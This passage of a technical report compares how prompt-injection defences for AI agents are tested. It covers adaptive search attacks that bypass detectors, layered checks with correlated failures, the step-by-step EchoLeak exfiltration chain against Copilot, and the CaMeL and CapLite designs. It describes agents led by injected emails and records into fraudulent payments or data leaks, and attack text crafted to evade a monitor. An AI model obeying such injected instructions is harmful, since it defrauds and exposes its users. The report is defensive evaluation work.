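| None | 85.0% | 42.2% | 69.7% | 41.2% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 86.5% | 54.4% | 65.2% | 17.4% |
| Delimiters | 81.0% | 45.6% | 67.6% | 36.4% |
| Injection detector | 50.4% | 19.8% | 21.6% | 5.2% |
| Tool filter | 81.7% | 48.8% | 17.4% | 12.8% |

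Which defence looks best depends on the attacker. Against the black-box fuzzer, the detector performed best and sandwiching was only about five points behind the tool filter. Against VeriGrey, the tool filter performed best and sandwiching barely helped. VeriGrey presents the injected task as a necessary step in the user's own task, so repeating the user's request does little to expose it.

The detector kept attack rates low, but the agent completed only about half of its tasks even when nobody was attacking. Part of the protection may come from the same false alarms that interrupt these tasks, because an agent that stops early never reaches the injection.

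The tool filter had the best balance in this experiment, though it lowered utility by about three points. Zhang and colleagues also added it to the coding agent Gemini CLI. VeriGrey then succeeded at five of the ten injection tasks instead of nine, and the agent still produced a patch for the bug every time. However, the filter can't remove the tool that runs commands, because a coding agent needs it for almost any job.

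### What happens after an alarm

He and colleagues tested PromptGuard, Meta's detector, in front of an agent based on Qwen3-4B in the experiments on PIPETTE, the system that rewards new attack techniques. They ran five fixed templates on 420 pairs of user and injection tasks.

| Template | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, PromptGuard | User task completed, no defence | User task completed, PromptGuard |
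|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order to ignore earlier instructions | 25.24% | 0.00% | 45.95% | 19.52% |
| InjecAgent's wording | 25.71% | 0.00% | 45.95% | 17.86% |
| AgentDojo's note from the user | 27.38% | 20.00% | 50.48% | 37.62% |
| Imitation of tool definitions | 41.90% | 31.19% | 48.10% | 36.43% |
| Imitation of chat markers | 46.19% | 0.24% | 31.90% | 16.19% |

A batch of only the first two templates and the last would have shown almost perfect protection, but the other two still got through in 20% and 31% of cases. The result depends on which attack classes the tester includes, so a report should give a separate rate for each.

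The last two columns show a drop in task completion that a test on clean content would have missed. With no attack, the agent completed 63.92% of its tasks with PromptGuard and 61.86% without it. Under the template that imitates chat markers, the agent with PromptGuard completed only 16.19%. PromptGuard stopped nearly all of those attacks, but the software discarded the whole flagged tool output, including the data the user had asked for. The agent that He and colleagues retrained with PIPETTE completed 58.10% of user tasks under the same attack, and the attack succeeded in 1.43% of cases.

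He and colleagues ran this comparison on their own system, and PromptGuard might have kept more of its utility under a different rule for handling alarms. Suppose the office assistant's mail tool returns the morning's five emails as one block of text. If one contains an injection and the software discards the block, the employee loses the other four. An outsider could exploit this by sending a crude injection every morning to keep the assistant from reading the mail. Checking each email separately would limit the damage to the hostile one. The tester should record utility under attack as well as on clean content, and state what the software does with a flagged item.

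### From a fixed batch to an adaptive attack

All five templates existed before the test and stayed the same throughout, but an attacker can study the defence and revise the text after each failure. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) defines both kinds of attack for agents that see web pages. Its non-adaptive attacker doesn't know the defence and uses one fixed pop-up. Its adaptive attacker knows the defence's inputs, prompts and decision rules, and uses feedback to revise the pop-up for each defence, but has no access to the weights.

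Earlier in 2025, Zhan, Fang and colleagues, in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, had bypassed eight defences with success rates above 50%. In October, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, reported a larger study of 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks:

- Prompting: Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching and RPO, which optimises a protective prompt.
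- Training: Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, which train the model on examples of attacks.
- Detectors: Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- Secret knowledge: Data Sentinel, which checks whether a model can still repeat a hidden key after reading the content, and MELON, which runs the agent a second time without the user's request and looks for tool calls that appear in both runs.

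Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but Nasr and colleagues bypassed most of them more than 90% of the time. For example, the reported attack success rate against Meta-SecAlign rose from 2% with AgentDojo's fixed attacks to 96% with a search attack.

In the search attack, as in TAP, one language model rewrites earlier attempts and another scores them, but the search keeps strong attempts of different kinds instead of only the highest-scoring ones. It could use up to 800 queries per scenario. For some other defences, the researchers trained an attacker by reinforcement learning, with 32 sessions of five attempts for each sample.

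The table gives results for seven defences. The attack rates come from 80 AgentDojo scenarios and the utility figures from the full benchmark. The fixed attack is AgentDojo's note from the user. A scenario counts as broken if the search found at least one working text.

| Defence | Utility, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini |
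|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

PIGuard and MELON most clearly show the danger of relying on a fixed batch. Both stopped every fixed attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro but failed in most scenarios against the search. Even the fixed attack succeeded more than a quarter of the time against Spotlighting, PromptGuard and Model Armor, so a careful fixed test would have raised doubts about them.

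The fixed attack template never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, with or without the defences. A company that used it to test a detector on this model would have recorded a perfect score even if the detector did not work. Running the batch first without the detector would have shown that the attack failed anyway.

The attacker rarely needed the full budget. The median successful search took 14 queries against Spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 13 against the undefended model. PIGuard raised the median to 46.

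The search used information that an outsider writing to our employee wouldn't have, namely the agent's output and, for the detectors, the confidence score for every attempt. But an attacker can download some of these detectors and practise on them, so hiding the score in the real system gives limited protection. Against MELON, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios on Llama 3.3 70B without information about how the defence worked, and in 95% with it. With that information, the search produced text that gave the model different instructions depending on whether it was summarising a file, which kept the harmful calls out of MELON's second run.

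Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants and US$20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison favours the people, since up to several hundred of them worked on each scenario and the search had one run.

The study left out tool filters and similar defences that fix the plan before the agent reads outside content, because most of the chosen attacks could not have worked against them. So its results don't contradict VeriGrey's good result for the tool filter. Nasr and colleagues suggest testing such defences on tasks where the agent must choose its next step based on what it reads.

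### Why rewording works

An earlier paper, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), attributes these failures to what the checks test for. A detector checks whether a text resembles an injection, but the company wants to know whether the agent's next action follows from the user's request. An attacker can keep the harmful goal and change the features the detector uses, for example by replacing an order with a statement that the action is part of a routine procedure.

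In symbols, let $s(x)$ be 1 if text $x$ gets past the check and makes the agent do the attacker's task, and 0 otherwise. A fixed batch of $n$ texts measures the average

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(x_i)$$

while the attacker needs only one $x$ for which $s(x) = 1$. An average of zero over known texts is compatible with the existence of many such texts outside the batch.

The paper tested seven published defences and an undefended agent on Qwen3-4B. The average success rate of the best attack against each rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. But the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable, so some of the rise probably comes from the choice of cases. Nasr and colleagues' results for search attacks don't have this problem, because they ran both kinds of attack on the same scenarios.

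### Defences since the study

Some developers of newer defences have narrowed their claims. *RAISED* (2026) presents a training method and claims robustness only against fixed attacks. It also reports tests with PISmith, the attacker trained by reinforcement learning. In most settings PISmith never succeeded, so it had no signal to learn from. These runs could have been reported as an attack success rate of zero, but *RAISED* doesn't count them as a success for the defence, on the grounds that a failed search isn't evidence of robustness.

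Other teams have tested their own defenses against adaptive attacks. The June paper by He and colleagues proposes RETA, which trains the model to reason about whether each action serves the user's task. Against two models trained this way, six adaptive attacks succeeded 2.92% and 3.75% of the time on average, and none exceeded 10%. The same team tested another defense, PIPETTE, against two adaptive searches on three models, and the searches succeeded between 0% and 10% of the time. On the model where PIPETTE did worst, one of the searches had succeeded in 92.5% of cases without the defense.

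These are large improvements, but the attacker in the PIPETTE test was weak. It used a model with 4 billion parameters and made at most 250 attempts on each of only 40 cases. It revised its texts after each failure but had no instructions aimed at PIPETTE. He et al. distinguish an attacker who knows the defence from one who learns by repeated attempts, and their experiment covers only the second.

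The strength of the attacker can decide a test's result. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used 16 cooperating agents that shared notes and had up to 320 attempts per scenario. They switched off the filters around Google's Gemini 4 Argon and gave the attacker harmless but unrelated actions as goals. Within 150 attempts, attackers based on three weaker Gemini models broke at most about 1% of the scenarios. An attacker based on Argon broke 13% within 150 attempts and 34% within 320. A tester who had only the weaker models would have reported that Argon resisted nearly every attack.

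In a smaller test, Kurakin and colleagues left the filters on. Against Gemini 3.6 Flash, a published adaptive attack succeeded in 2 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, and a version of their own attack, limited to 25 queries per scenario, succeeded in 6. The filters and the model together stopped both attacks in most scenarios, but 25 queries is far fewer than the 800 that Nasr and colleagues allowed.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports one exception to the general pattern. It tested nine configurations against an adaptive attacker. The only one that leaked no secrets, over 15,000 attacks, used a filter in the application's own code, outside the model, to check each reply before delivery.

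### Using a fixed batch

A fixed batch is good for finding regressions, which are failures that a change introduces. Suppose the old version of the office's detector caught 950 of 1,000 known samples and the new version catches 940. The new version might catch 30 samples that the old one missed and miss 40 that the old one caught, so the tester should list every sample whose verdict changed. If those 40 are all fake invoices, the update is much worse for this company than it looks from the totals.

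The batch can also show which known classes of attack a check catches, at which entry points, and how often it raises a false alarm on a stated sample. A result such as "12 false alarms on 1,200 ordinary emails from September" is useful, but the company can't use it to predict how often the check will flag ordinary invoices in Polish if the sample contained none.

Passing a batch test doesn't guarantee that a check will reject attacks nobody has written yet. The upper bounds in the previous section hold only for texts drawn in the same way as the test samples, and an attacker looks for texts that differ from them. Adaptive tests can't provide that guarantee either. According to Nasr and colleagues, an evaluation can at most fail to prove that a defence is broken. Such a failure is stronger evidence for the defence when the attacker knew how it worked, had a capable model and a large budget,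 and succeeded against the same agent with the defence switched off.

The two methods can share material. BrowseSafe-Adapt, the adaptive part of *BrowseSafe++*, first tries the injection already on the page. If that fails, one model reviews the agent's run to find out why, and another revises the text. The software resets the sandbox before each new attempt. The office tester could use the same process on every sample the detector catches, then add the successful revisions to the next fixed batch. The tester should withhold some of these revisions from the detector's developers, or the next batch will measure only whether the detector has learned those texts.

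Some hostile content has no features that a detector could flag. For example, a fraudulent invoice can list a plausible supplier and amount with the attacker's account number, and contain no instruction to the model. A check strict enough to block it would also block many genuine invoices, so whether the money is sent depends on what the assistant and the payment agent can do after reading it.

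## What can batch tests show about resistance to intrusion?

Suppose an outsider's email contains two injection tasks for the office assistant: have the payment agent transfer £4,800 to the outsider's account, and send a supplier's contract to an outside address. Five layers of the system could stop the attack.

| Layer | How it stops the attack | What to log | How to test it separately |
|---|---|---|---|
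| Input check | The detector removes the email | The verdict, and the text that went on to the model | Run the detector on the samples without the agent |
| The assistant's model | It summarises the email and ignores the instructions | The model's full input and output | Switch the detector off |
| Permission check | The payment software rejects an account that isn't on the supplier list | The requested transfer, and the rule that blocked it | Send the request directly, without the model |
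| Human approval | A person in finance declines the transfer | What the approval screen displayed, and the decision | Mix planted requests with genuine ones |
| Limits on outgoing data | The mail server refuses to send the contract to an unknown address | Every attempted message and connection | Send the file directly from the assistant's account |

The tester scores the two injection tasks separately because the permission check and human approval protect the money, while the limits on outgoing data protect the contract. The people who approve payments shouldn't know which requests are planted, because anyone who expects an attack will check requests more carefully than usual.

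### Why the final outcome can't identify the layer

Imagine that two companies each send 100 of these emails to their assistants. At the first company, the model ignores all 100. At the second, the model requests the transfer 60 times, and the payment software blocks each request because the account isn't on the supplier list. No money moves at either company, so both report an attack success rate of zero. If they later allow payments to new suppliers, the first is still protected against these emails, but the second could make up to 60 fraudulent transfers.

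To separate such cases, Han (2026), in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, placed a gateway between the agent and its model. The gateway recorded every request and response, including any labels that the agent's software had added to incoming text. Each attack had one of four outcomes:

- The model refused, or did only the harmless part of the task.
- The model started the attack and then broke it off.
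- The model went through with the attack, but the agent's software blocked it.
- The attack succeeded.

The attacks came from an outside agent with a valid login, which tried to make the target install a program that would give the attacker lasting access. In 900 runs, the model refused 50.1% of the attacks and stopped partway through another 13.8%. The agent's software blocked 9.1%, and 27.0% succeeded. However, a layer should be judged only on the attacks that reach it. The model let 325 attacks through to the software, which blocked 82 of them, or about 25%.

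Han ran the same five models in three kinds of agent software.

| Agent software | Model refused | Model broke off, or software blocked | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | 69.3% | 18.7% | 12.0% |
| OpenClaw | 35.0% | 41.0% | 24.0% |
| Claude Code | 46.0% | 9.0% | 45.0% |

Attacks succeeded about half as often in OpenClaw as in Claude Code, even though the models refused less often in OpenClaw. A tester who saw only the last column might have wrongly credited refusals for OpenClaw's lower success rate. Judging by the logs, the models may have refused most often in Hermes because it prefaces each message with a warning that the sender is untrusted.

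Han tuned the attacks to produce all four outcomes, so the percentages don't estimate the risk to a real product. An LLM agent classified the outcomes, and a person decided the cases where its two readings disagreed.

Only the traffic between the agent and its model passes through the gateway, so the office tester also needs records from the payment software and the mail server, stored where the assistant can't change them. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) includes a test of whether an attacker can tamper with an agent's log files.

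### Switching layers off and assuming a hijacked model

Later layers may receive very few attacks. If the detector and the model stop 998 of 1,000 emails, only two reach the permission check. The tester can learn more about it by switching off the earlier layers one at a time and repeating the batch. This also reveals layers that add nothing or do harm. *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (2026) reports that several defences made agents more likely to follow injections.

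In the most direct test of the later layers, the tester assumes that an attacker has already hijacked the model, writes the harmful tool call, and sends it to the software that normally receives the model's calls. *Parallax* (Fokou, 2026) calls this assume-compromise evaluation. Fokou first ran attacks with the model in place, but all three models refused every attack. The attack success rate was therefore 0% with or without the protective software, so these runs couldn't show whether the software worked.

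Fokou then sent 280 harmful actions directly to the software, which combines fixed rules, a trained classifier, a language model judge and human approval. With its default settings, it blocked 277 (98.9%) and none of 50 legitimate actions. With the strictest settings, it blocked all 280 but also 18 of the 50 legitimate actions (36%). New attacks might succeed more often, because Fokou developed both the software and the tests, and added rules to close gaps that the tests had revealed. Because the tests included only 50 legitimate actions, the true rate of false alarms with the default settings could be almost 6%.

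In the office example, the tester would ask the payment software to transfer £4,800 to an unknown account. The tester would then try what a hijacked assistant might do next, such as splitting the sum into two transfers of £2,400 or giving a known supplier's name with a new account number. If any of these payments goes through without a person's approval, only the detector and the model protect the money. The tester still needs complete runs to measure how often an email would hijack the model.

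### Three layers that each miss 10%

Companies add layers of defense hoping that one will catch what another misses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual calculation, which assumes that the layers fail independently and multiplies their miss rates to get the chance that an attack gets past all of them. If a detector, a model and a permission check each miss 10% of attacks, that chance is $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$, or 0.1%.

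Layers often fail on the same attacks, however. Suppose 10% of the samples are well-disguised invoices. Each layer misses 55% of these and 5% of the other samples, so its overall miss rate is still $0.1 \times 0.55 + 0.9 \times 0.05 = 0.10$. Even if the layers fail independently within each group, the share of attacks that get past all three is

$$0.1 \times 0.55^3 + 0.9 \times 0.05^3 \approx 0.017$$

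or 1.7%, about 17 times the first estimate. If all three layers missed exactly the same samples, it would be 10%.

A formula that also works for correlated failures uses each layer's miss rate on the attacks that got past the layers before it. If $M_i$ means that layer $i$ misses the attack,

$$P(\text{all miss}) = P(M_1) \times P(M_2 \mid M_1) \times P(M_3 \mid M_1, M_2)$$

In the example, the three factors are 10%, 32.5% and about 52%. The tester can estimate them from the logs of complete runs if enough attacks reach the last layer. Testing each layer separately on the whole batch would give 10% for each, so the tester would miss the increase.

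Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this effect on 560 agent actions that a protective layer should block. A set of fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4% of them, and a language model judge missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% predicted for independent failures. Two judges that each missed 10.5% together missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% predicted for independent failures. Using judges from different companies did not clearly help.

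These results suggest that combining different kinds of checks works better than adding a second judge. But the rules missed 52.9% of the harmful actions in a field they weren't written for, and the tests didn't include an attacker trying to get past either layer.

Yang's results also depended on whether cases that a judge referred to a person counted as caught. One judge referred 47 of the 560 actions. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those counted as caught and 9.8% if they didn't. In the office, referring a payment to the finance department prevents the fraud only if someone there declines it. The tester should therefore report referrals separately, along with what the person decided.

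### EchoLeak

An attacker can look for a way past each layer and then combine them. Researchers at the company Aim Security did this in January 2025 with Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's mail and files. The flaw, EchoLeak, has the official identifier CVE-2025-32711. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how the attack worked:

1. An outsider sent an email that looked like an ordinary business request, and Microsoft's injection detector let it through.
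2. The employee later asked Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal information.
3. Copilot followed the email's instructions and put confidential data into a web address in its answer. A filter for outside links failed to recognise it.
4. The employee's software contacted the address automatically when it displayed the answer.
5. A browser policy allowed such requests only to approved sites. The attack got past it by using an approved Microsoft service to pass the data on.

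After the researchers bypassed the detector and the link filter, the employee still had to click a link. Automatic loading removed the need for a click, but the browser policy blocked the request until the researchers found the approved service. A test that recorded only whether data left automatically would have counted the blocked version as a failed attack, even though only the browser policy was still stopping it. Multiplying the layers' average miss rates would also have been a poor way to measure resistance, because the researchers kept searching until they got past every layer.

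Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure on 11 June, and reported no known attacks on customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier attack on the same product that required the user to click a link.

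In a related attack called ShadowLeak, a hostile email made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent send private data from the user's inbox to an outside address. The request came from the provider's servers, so the user's browser and the company's monitoring might have no record of it. A tester can detect such a leak by running the receiving server and recording every request that arrives.

### What CaMeL guarantees

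The detector and link filter in Copilot had to recognise hostile content. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, restricts what an injection can change even if nothing recognises it. *CaMeLoT* (2026) and Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it works:

1. A planning model reads the user's request but no outside content, and writes a short program containing the tool calls.
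2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the calls.
3. If the program needs something from an email or document, a second model reads the text and extracts it. This model has no tools.
4. The interpreter tracks where each value came from.
5. Before each tool call, it checks the values against a security policy. For example, a policy can stop private data from going to someone who isn't allowed to see it.

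If the employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the program contains no payment step, and nothing in the mail can add one. Outside text can affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't create a new one. This protection also covers wording nobody has tried yet, whereas a batch test can only sample possible attacks.

CaMeL doesn't guarantee that the extracted values are correct. Like a tool filter, it has to allow a payment when the employee asks for one, and the invoice may contain a false account number. A policy can block payments to account numbers from outside sources until a person confirms them.

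CaMeL's policy checks can be essential to stopping injections. When *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with the checks off, 138 of 141 injections in one category succeeded on one model. With the checks on, every attack failed, but the agent completed far fewer of its legitimate tasks. Two attacks in another category also succeeded with the checks off, because the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, and the agent wrote a program that carried out whatever instructions the file contained.

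### The cost in utility, and designs based on permissions

In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested CaMeL against AgentDojo's fixed attack message on 15 open models, 13 of them small. They compared it with Progent, in which the agent's own model writes a list of permissions for each request, and with their own design, CapLite. In CapLite, ordinary code allows an action such as a payment only if the user's request states the recipient, the amount and any other value that determines whom or what the action affects.

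| Design | User tasks completed, no attack | Successful attacks out of 13,935 | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 59.4% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 676 | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 0 | 17,100 |

CaMeL failed many tasks because small models often can't write a working program. On Granite-4.2-8B, 68% of runs produced no runnable program. No attack succeeded on that model, largely because the agent did very little. With Progent, the model can write permissions that are too broad, and attacks succeeded on 14 of the 15 models.

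CapLite's rule is so strict that if the employee asks the assistant to pay an invoice without giving the account number, the software has to ask for confirmation. Xu and colleagues counted such requests as failed tasks. CapLite also doesn't restrict the wording of messages or the final answer, so an injection could still produce a misleading summary.

Stronger models lose less utility under CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on multi-step professional tasks, and CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average. The two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, lost an average of 13.4 points.

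### When protected agents work together

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that CaMeL's guarantee for single agents doesn't extend to a system of several agents. They ran three agents under CaMeL, without additional security policies, and asked the orchestrator to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. A hostile record in the database reached the orchestrator only as data. The orchestrator then put the summary into its instructions to the agent that sends messages. That agent's planning model treated the whole text as a user's request and wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

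Multi-CaMeL uses separate channels for instructions and outside data when one agent calls another. Across five models, each tested on 949 cases, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted all these attacks even without CaMeL, so the batch is weak evidence about stronger attacks, and the main argument for multi-CaMeL is its design.

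A design with a guarantee still needs testing, because the code that enforces the guarantee may contain mistakes and the policies may be too loose. Tests also reveal cases outside the guarantee. According to *The LLMbda Calculus*, two attacks counted as successes in CaMeL's original evaluation. One was a payment that a document requested, a case that CaMeL's threat model excludes. The other counted only because AgentDojo's check wrongly treated quotations from hotel reviews as a successful attack.

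A tester can also check a guarantee directly. Xu and colleagues searched the logs of 25,452 CapLite runs for executed calls that broke the rules and found none. This check can catch a forbidden call even when the attack later fails for another reason.

### What NVIDIA's testers kept finding

Some agents lack much simpler protections. In July 2026, NVIDIA's AI Red Team described six months of testing agents, from coding tools to assistants that run continuously. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* lists four recurring failures:

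- The agent lacked access control. Some agents held an employee's login details but would respond to any authorised user on the internal network.
- The agent's tools could run arbitrary code. Language model judges tended to approve routine commands, such as installing a package, that could also run an attacker's code.
- Nothing restricted outgoing network connections.
- The agent could read passwords and keys in plain text.

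NVIDIA's account is based on its practitioners' experience and doesn't report how many agents the team tested or how often each failure occurred. The list describes only agents that the team managed to exploit. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) recommends similar controls, including accounts with few permissions and strict filtering of network traffic.

Limits on network connections slowed NVIDIA's testers and made their attacks less reliable, but the testers could often still get the agent to reveal passwords in the chat. A blocked connection therefore shows only that data can't leave by that route. In the office, the tester should also look for confidential data in the assistant's replies, outgoing mail and calendar invitations.

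### When to test again

A test result applies to a particular combination of model, tools, permissions and surrounding software. Replacing the model with a larger one can make the agent easier to attack. Under Progent, the attack success rate rose from 3.0% with Qwen3-1.7B to 14.2% with Qwen3-32B.

A new version of a judge can also change the results. In Yang's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 of the 560 harmful actions and raised false alarms on 76 of 379 harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 and raised only 4 false alarms. But earlier verdicts from Sonnet 4.6, collected with different instructions and larger batches, had 38 misses and 6 false alarms. How the company uses the judge may therefore matter as much as which version it uses.

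The provider may also switch models without notice. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for 112 batches, but Claude Opus 4.8 answered 50 of them. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the switch was the response field that names the model. The tester should record this field for every call and request a fixed version where possible. The tester should also test again after any of the following changes.

| Change | What to test |
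|---|---|
| New version of the agent's model, a detector or a judge | The whole batch, ordinary tasks without attacks, and new adaptive attacks |
| New or updated tool | Injections in its description and output, and chains that include it |
| Broader permissions or a higher payment limit | Harmful calls sent directly, as if the model were hijacked |
| New agent or source of text | Attacks through the new entry point, including any later effects |
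| New instructions, detector threshold or approval screen | The affected layer, then complete runs |
| Newly published attack or a security incident | The attack and variations on it |

Outside vendors can change their services without telling the company, so the tester should also run a small batch on a regular schedule and compare both the logs and the final outcomes with those from earlier runs. The log may show that the assistant has started to request a transfer and that only the supplier list is blocking it, while the ledger still shows no transfer.
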